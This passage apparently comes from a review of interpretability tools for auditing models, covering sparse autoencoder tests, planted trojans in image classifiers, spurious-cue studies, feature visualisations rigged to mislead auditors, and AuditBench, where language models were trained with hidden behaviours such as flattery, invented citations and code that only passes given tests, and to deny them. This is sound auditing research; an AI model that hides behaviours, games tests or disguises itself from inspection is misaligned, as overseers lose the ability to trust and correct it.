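The same researchers then tested autoencoders on two real language models. For comparison, they trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, these versions should score much worse than fully trained ones.

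| Test | Ordinary training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features detect known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely features can change the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores were nearly the same, so high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. The similarity doesn't show that training is useless, though, because each partly random version could still learn something. In one version, a direction could turn until its cosine with its starting position fell to 0.8, which would allow a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that position. That is a substantial match, since two random directions in the smaller language model's activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

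Sparse autoencoders may also have no advantage over simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, and Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a language model just as sparsely. SHIFT and *FailSAE* provide the best evidence to the contrary among the cases here, because in both, sparse features beat the model's own neurons or activations at a useful task. But neither comparison included a partly random dictionary. Repeating SHIFT with one would show whether removing the gender bias depended on the directions the autoencoder learned.

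In the aircraft study, switching off a single feature had little effect, although blurring the image around the region that activated it changed the prediction in 22 percent of cases. The reason may be that related features still carried the same evidence. SHIFT leaves less of that evidence behind because it removes a whole set of related features.

### Features that disappear and names that are wrong

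The features also depend on the autoencoder's settings. A larger dictionary can separate details that a smaller one merges, so it might be better for finding rare weaknesses. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They varied the dictionary's size and k, the number of features the autoencoder keeps for each input.

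Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of rare features that stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. Dictionary size changed that share by only about 2 percentage points. The higher k also improved the reconstruction, so a developer choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error would have picked the setting with the least stable rare features.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the cut-off between features the autoencoder keeps and those it drops. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. A slight rewording could change the last two scores to 2.99 and 3.02. The third feature would then replace the second, although the evidence for both had hardly changed. A developer who rewords an article to test a feature could mistake this swap for proof that the feature depends on particular words. The researchers reduced the problem by adding a training objective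 that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the share of rare features that stayed active by 8.8 points, with little effect on the reconstruction.

Even a stable feature can have the wrong description. With thousands of features to describe, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions and the same or another model grade them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to check this process for 16,384 features of a language model. In the experts' sessions, only 45 to 51 percent of the features ended up as "well explained". Most of the others seemed to respond to texts with no common pattern, so a better description wouldn't have helped.

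These percentages are rough because each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest, often wrongly. The comparison with automatic grading is more informative. Among the 233 features that Kim and colleagues reviewed more carefully, 58 percent of those with no pattern counted as well explained when judged by the automatic grades alone. The experts recognised that most of these features had no pattern, and combining all three experts' judgements gave better results than using any one expert's.

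The X-ray study also relied on a language model's descriptions, but it was less vulnerable to such mistakes. It combined at least 24 features, so a few wrong names would have had a limited effect. The researchers then measured whether acting on the names improved the classifier. Someone who reads a single feature in a tool such as SAEfarer doesn't have either of these safeguards.

A feature's name can also be correct but incomplete. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate until the expert compared the two features. A developer who deleted the first feature to stop a classifier from using words beginning with "sta" would leave the feature for "state" in place.

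## Testing whether the tools help people find planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's flaws, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed or whether its account of one is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves, because they then know what triggers it and can check whether someone using the tool identifies the trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Stephen Casper and the other developers of SNAFUE planted 12 flaws in an image classifier and tested whether 1,000 people could identify the triggers from the output of nine tools.

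### Twelve trojans

A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so a trojan resembles a natural flaw that a test set misses.

The researchers started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more passes over the data, after altering a small share of the images or labels. They planted four trojans of each kind:

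| Kind | Trigger | Images altered per trojan | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | 1 in 3,000 | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in another texture | 1 in 3,000 | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | 1 in 1,500 | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

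Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the others each worked on only one class. For example, pasting a strawberry into a photograph of a red wolf made the network label it "goose". To limit the effect to wolves, the researchers also pasted strawberries into photographs of other classes and left those labels unchanged. Planting all the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

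The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic because the researchers changed only the labels. The network learned to associate forks with cicadas much as an ordinary network learns to associate them with food.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods under easy conditions, using images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's true position and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. A heatmap that matches the patch no better than the edge detector does is of little use for finding the trigger.

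Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were only modestly better than the edge detector on average. The researchers warn that occlusion has known problems with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so it may do worse on other flaws.

The test compares heatmaps with the patch pixel by pixel, which may be too strict. A heatmap that marked only the eyes and mouth of the smiley would score poorly, although a person could probably work out the trigger from it. But the test also made the task easier by supplying an image already known to set off the flaw, which a developer would not have.

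### Nine tools and a thousand people

The other nine tools don't need an image containing the trigger. Seven came from earlier work:

- TABOR, which tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger
- adversarial patches
- the patches that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made by changing activations inside an image generator
- four versions of feature visualisation, which showed either the output neuron for the target class or neurons inside the network, each with two ways of representing the image

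The researchers added SNAFUE and a version of the generator method that retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches.

Each tool produced ten pictures per trojan. One hundred people saw each tool's pictures, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine tools together. For every trojan, they tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

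*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people using the best single tool identified the trigger correctly 49 percent of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed, about 42 percent recognised it. The most successful tools were the two generator methods, SNAFUE, and feature visualisation of the output neuron with one way of representing images. TABOR and feature visualisation with the other way of representing images showed no convincing success.

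No tool reliably helped people find the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, an overall score of 49 percent means they averaged about 67 percent on the other eight. The best tools were therefore fairly helpful for flaws involving objects and nearly useless for those involving texture.

Showing people the pictures from all nine tools gave the highest score, but the advantage over the best single tool wasn't statistically significant. The researchers still recommend combining tools, because each tends to produce certain kinds of picture and it is hard to predict which will work for a given trojan.

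### Why internal neurons were less helpful

Visualising internal neurons helped people less than visualising the output neuron. To choose the internal neurons, the researchers doubled each penultimate-layer activation on validation images and kept the ten neurons that most raised the target's score. Doubling an activation in that layer raises the logit by exactly the neuron's contribution, so this method ranks neurons by average contribution, much like Singla and Feizi's.

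The researchers give two likely reasons for the poor result. A network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so no single neuron shows it clearly. Many of the ten neurons will also respond to normal features of the target class, which distract people from the trigger.

The choice of images may be a third reason. Validation photographs rarely contain a smiley emoji, so a neuron that responds to one would add almost nothing to the "bullfrog" score on average and would rank low. The result therefore casts doubt on using ordinary data to find neurons as much as on the neurons themselves.

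In a separate experiment, the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection of images that SNAFUE searches. SNAFUE's ten final images included the correct trigger for only two of the four trojans.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The researchers note that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the answer, so natural flaws may be much harder to find. Choosing from eight options is also easier than naming a trigger unaided. They suspect that TABOR sometimes appeared to succeed because its noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others.

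Planted flaws may be harder to find in one respect, though, because the researchers chose the target classes at random. A developer might guess from common sense that a classifier associates feeders with hummingbirds, but not that it associates forks with cicadas. The scores are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural flaws a developer would find.

### The 2024 competition

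The researchers then invited others to beat the 49 percent result. Entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and 100 people again chose from eight options. Yun and colleagues set a new record by refining the method that retrains an image generator.

The network also contained four secret natural-feature trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Finding these was a more realistic task, because entrants had to name the triggers themselves. Yun and colleagues found all four, as did Angus Nicolson with a method called TextCAVs. Two other entries found three, and an entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

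TextCAVs works directly in the network's feature space. Nicolson trained a linear layer to convert CLIP embeddings into the network's activations, so that any word becomes a direction v in the feature space. The sensitivity of class k to that word is then

v · ∇_h logit_k

This resembles the attribution formula for activation atlases, with the word's direction in place of an image's activations. Nicolson calculated it for a long list of words in the flawed network and in an ordinary ImageNet network, then looked for the words whose results differed most between the two. His entry ranked only third on the 12 known trojans, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, so success on one task did not guarantee success on the other.

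Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the flawed network with a clean one. The comparison filters out the normal features of the target class, which had distracted people in the earlier test. But a developer who trained a classifier on biased photographs has no clean copy to compare it with, and another network trained on the same photographs would probably share the flaw.

Together, the tools in the original study and the competition helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but not the style trojans. Casper and colleagues suggest that either current tools show styles poorly or people without training can't recognise these particular styles.

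### When people don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious cues instead of trojans. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image in one class had a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

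They tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a user-supplied concept, and the other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag in flawed models, but they also highlighted it in normal ones. The table shows how closely each heatmap of a tagged image resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

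| Heatmap method | Bone age, flawed model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, flawed model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a heatmap could easily conclude that the model relies on the tag when it actually ignores it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

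A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared flawed and normal models on such images and concluded that the heatmaps give no clear warning. However, the heatmaps did differ for bone age. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' rule of thumb counts as weak. But someone with only one model can't see this difference, and it doesn't identify the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from the two kinds of model, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

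Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives median answers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
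|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps and TCAV made people who hadn't been warned somewhat less willing to recommend the flawed model, but their median answer was still neutral. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model. TCAV can test only concepts that someone thinks to supply, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a cue.

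Enouen and Galhotra gave participants in their 2025 study similar help. The instructions explained spurious cues with an example about wolves and snow, and the researchers had added some suspicious concepts to one model's list. The study therefore measured how well people can remove a bad concept that they have been shown, which is easier than finding one.

### Comparing flawed networks with normal ones

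Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, removed people from the test. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 abnormal ones. If z is a tool's picture for the network under test and z_1, …, z_12 are its pictures for the normal networks, all made from the same photograph, the anomaly score is

(average distance from z to the z_i) / (average distance between the z_i)

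Another neural network measured the distances in a way that roughly matches human judgements of similarity. A tool counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than every normal network's.

The researchers tested four heatmap methods and caricatures, a kind of feature visualisation that shows how a layer represents a given photograph. All five detected most of the networks whose training differed drastically, such as robust models. The table shows how many of the subtler cases they detected. The spurious cue was a class number printed in the corner of some training images.

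| Method | Trojans (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures were best at detecting trojans and Integrated Gradients at detecting spurious cues, which supports combining tools. No method detected that a class was missing. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing one class barely changes the learned features, because most features are used for several classes.

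They also tested whether the pictures were most unusual for the images on which a network misbehaved. More than half of the AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is no better than chance for a sample of this size. But heatmaps did very well on trojans, with AUCs of at least 0.94. This is compatible with the poor results against the edge detector, because a heatmap can look very different from those of 12 clean networks without marking the trigger's exact position.

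The researchers designed the test to be easy. Real networks differ in more than their starting point, and half of the trojans had affected 30 to 50 percent of the training data. Failures are therefore stronger evidence than successes. But a computed distance may miss a small detail that a person would notice, so the test doesn't directly show what people could find.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

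A feature visualisation can also be clear and wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one example, a neuron responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Let F be the activation of a feather neuron and D that of a doughnut neuron. The researchers added a detector E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an artificial image, and combined the three into a new neuron:

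A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Here, k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, the optimiser starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, so E stays at 0, the second term is zero, and the optimiser maximises D.

The researchers did this for every output neuron of InceptionV1, the network used for the first activation atlases. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A different method made all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Visualisations activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do, so the method could add a signal that stayed at zero for every photograph. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) later showed that such deception doesn't require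 changing the network's architecture, though it also describes a way to detect the manipulation.

These attacks matter mainly when an outside auditor inspects a model that its developer wants to disguise. To check whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. They scaled the similarity of activations so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Visualisations scored close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations about as unlike those of a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose only in the last third.

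This is good evidence that optimised images and photographs are processed differently inside the network on the way to a high class score. A visualisation can still show a real trigger even if the early layers process it unusually. The main experiment also used an ordinary network, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues visualised components of a robust one.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes. It isn't even enough to tell which extreme the new activation will be closer to, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about typical networks, but nobody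 can rely on them without further evidence.

The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The tests with pasted baseballs and with photographs of empty bird feeders confirmed such hypotheses.

### Tests since 2025

Recent benchmarks include more planted flaws but use AI agents instead of human participants. Li and colleagues tested their agent on 130 image models with 18 kinds of planted dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for a condition, so one model, for example, lowers its score for a bird unless the bird is on a beach. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, described the planted dependence better when it could test and revise its conclusions, usually over two to four rounds. However, the flaw comes from a rule that joins two detectors, not from features a network has learned. The benchmark therefore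 suits tools that test a model from outside and provides little evidence about inspecting a feature space.

The closest recent test of sparse features uses language models instead of classifiers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

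The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has another model write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

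The set-up may have put sparse features at a disadvantage. The agent saw only features that were active on 50 general prompts, and those prompts might not trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The autoencoder also came from earlier work on the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for a behaviour added later.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. People may do better with such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams, using a range of auditing tools, discovered a language model's hidden objective.
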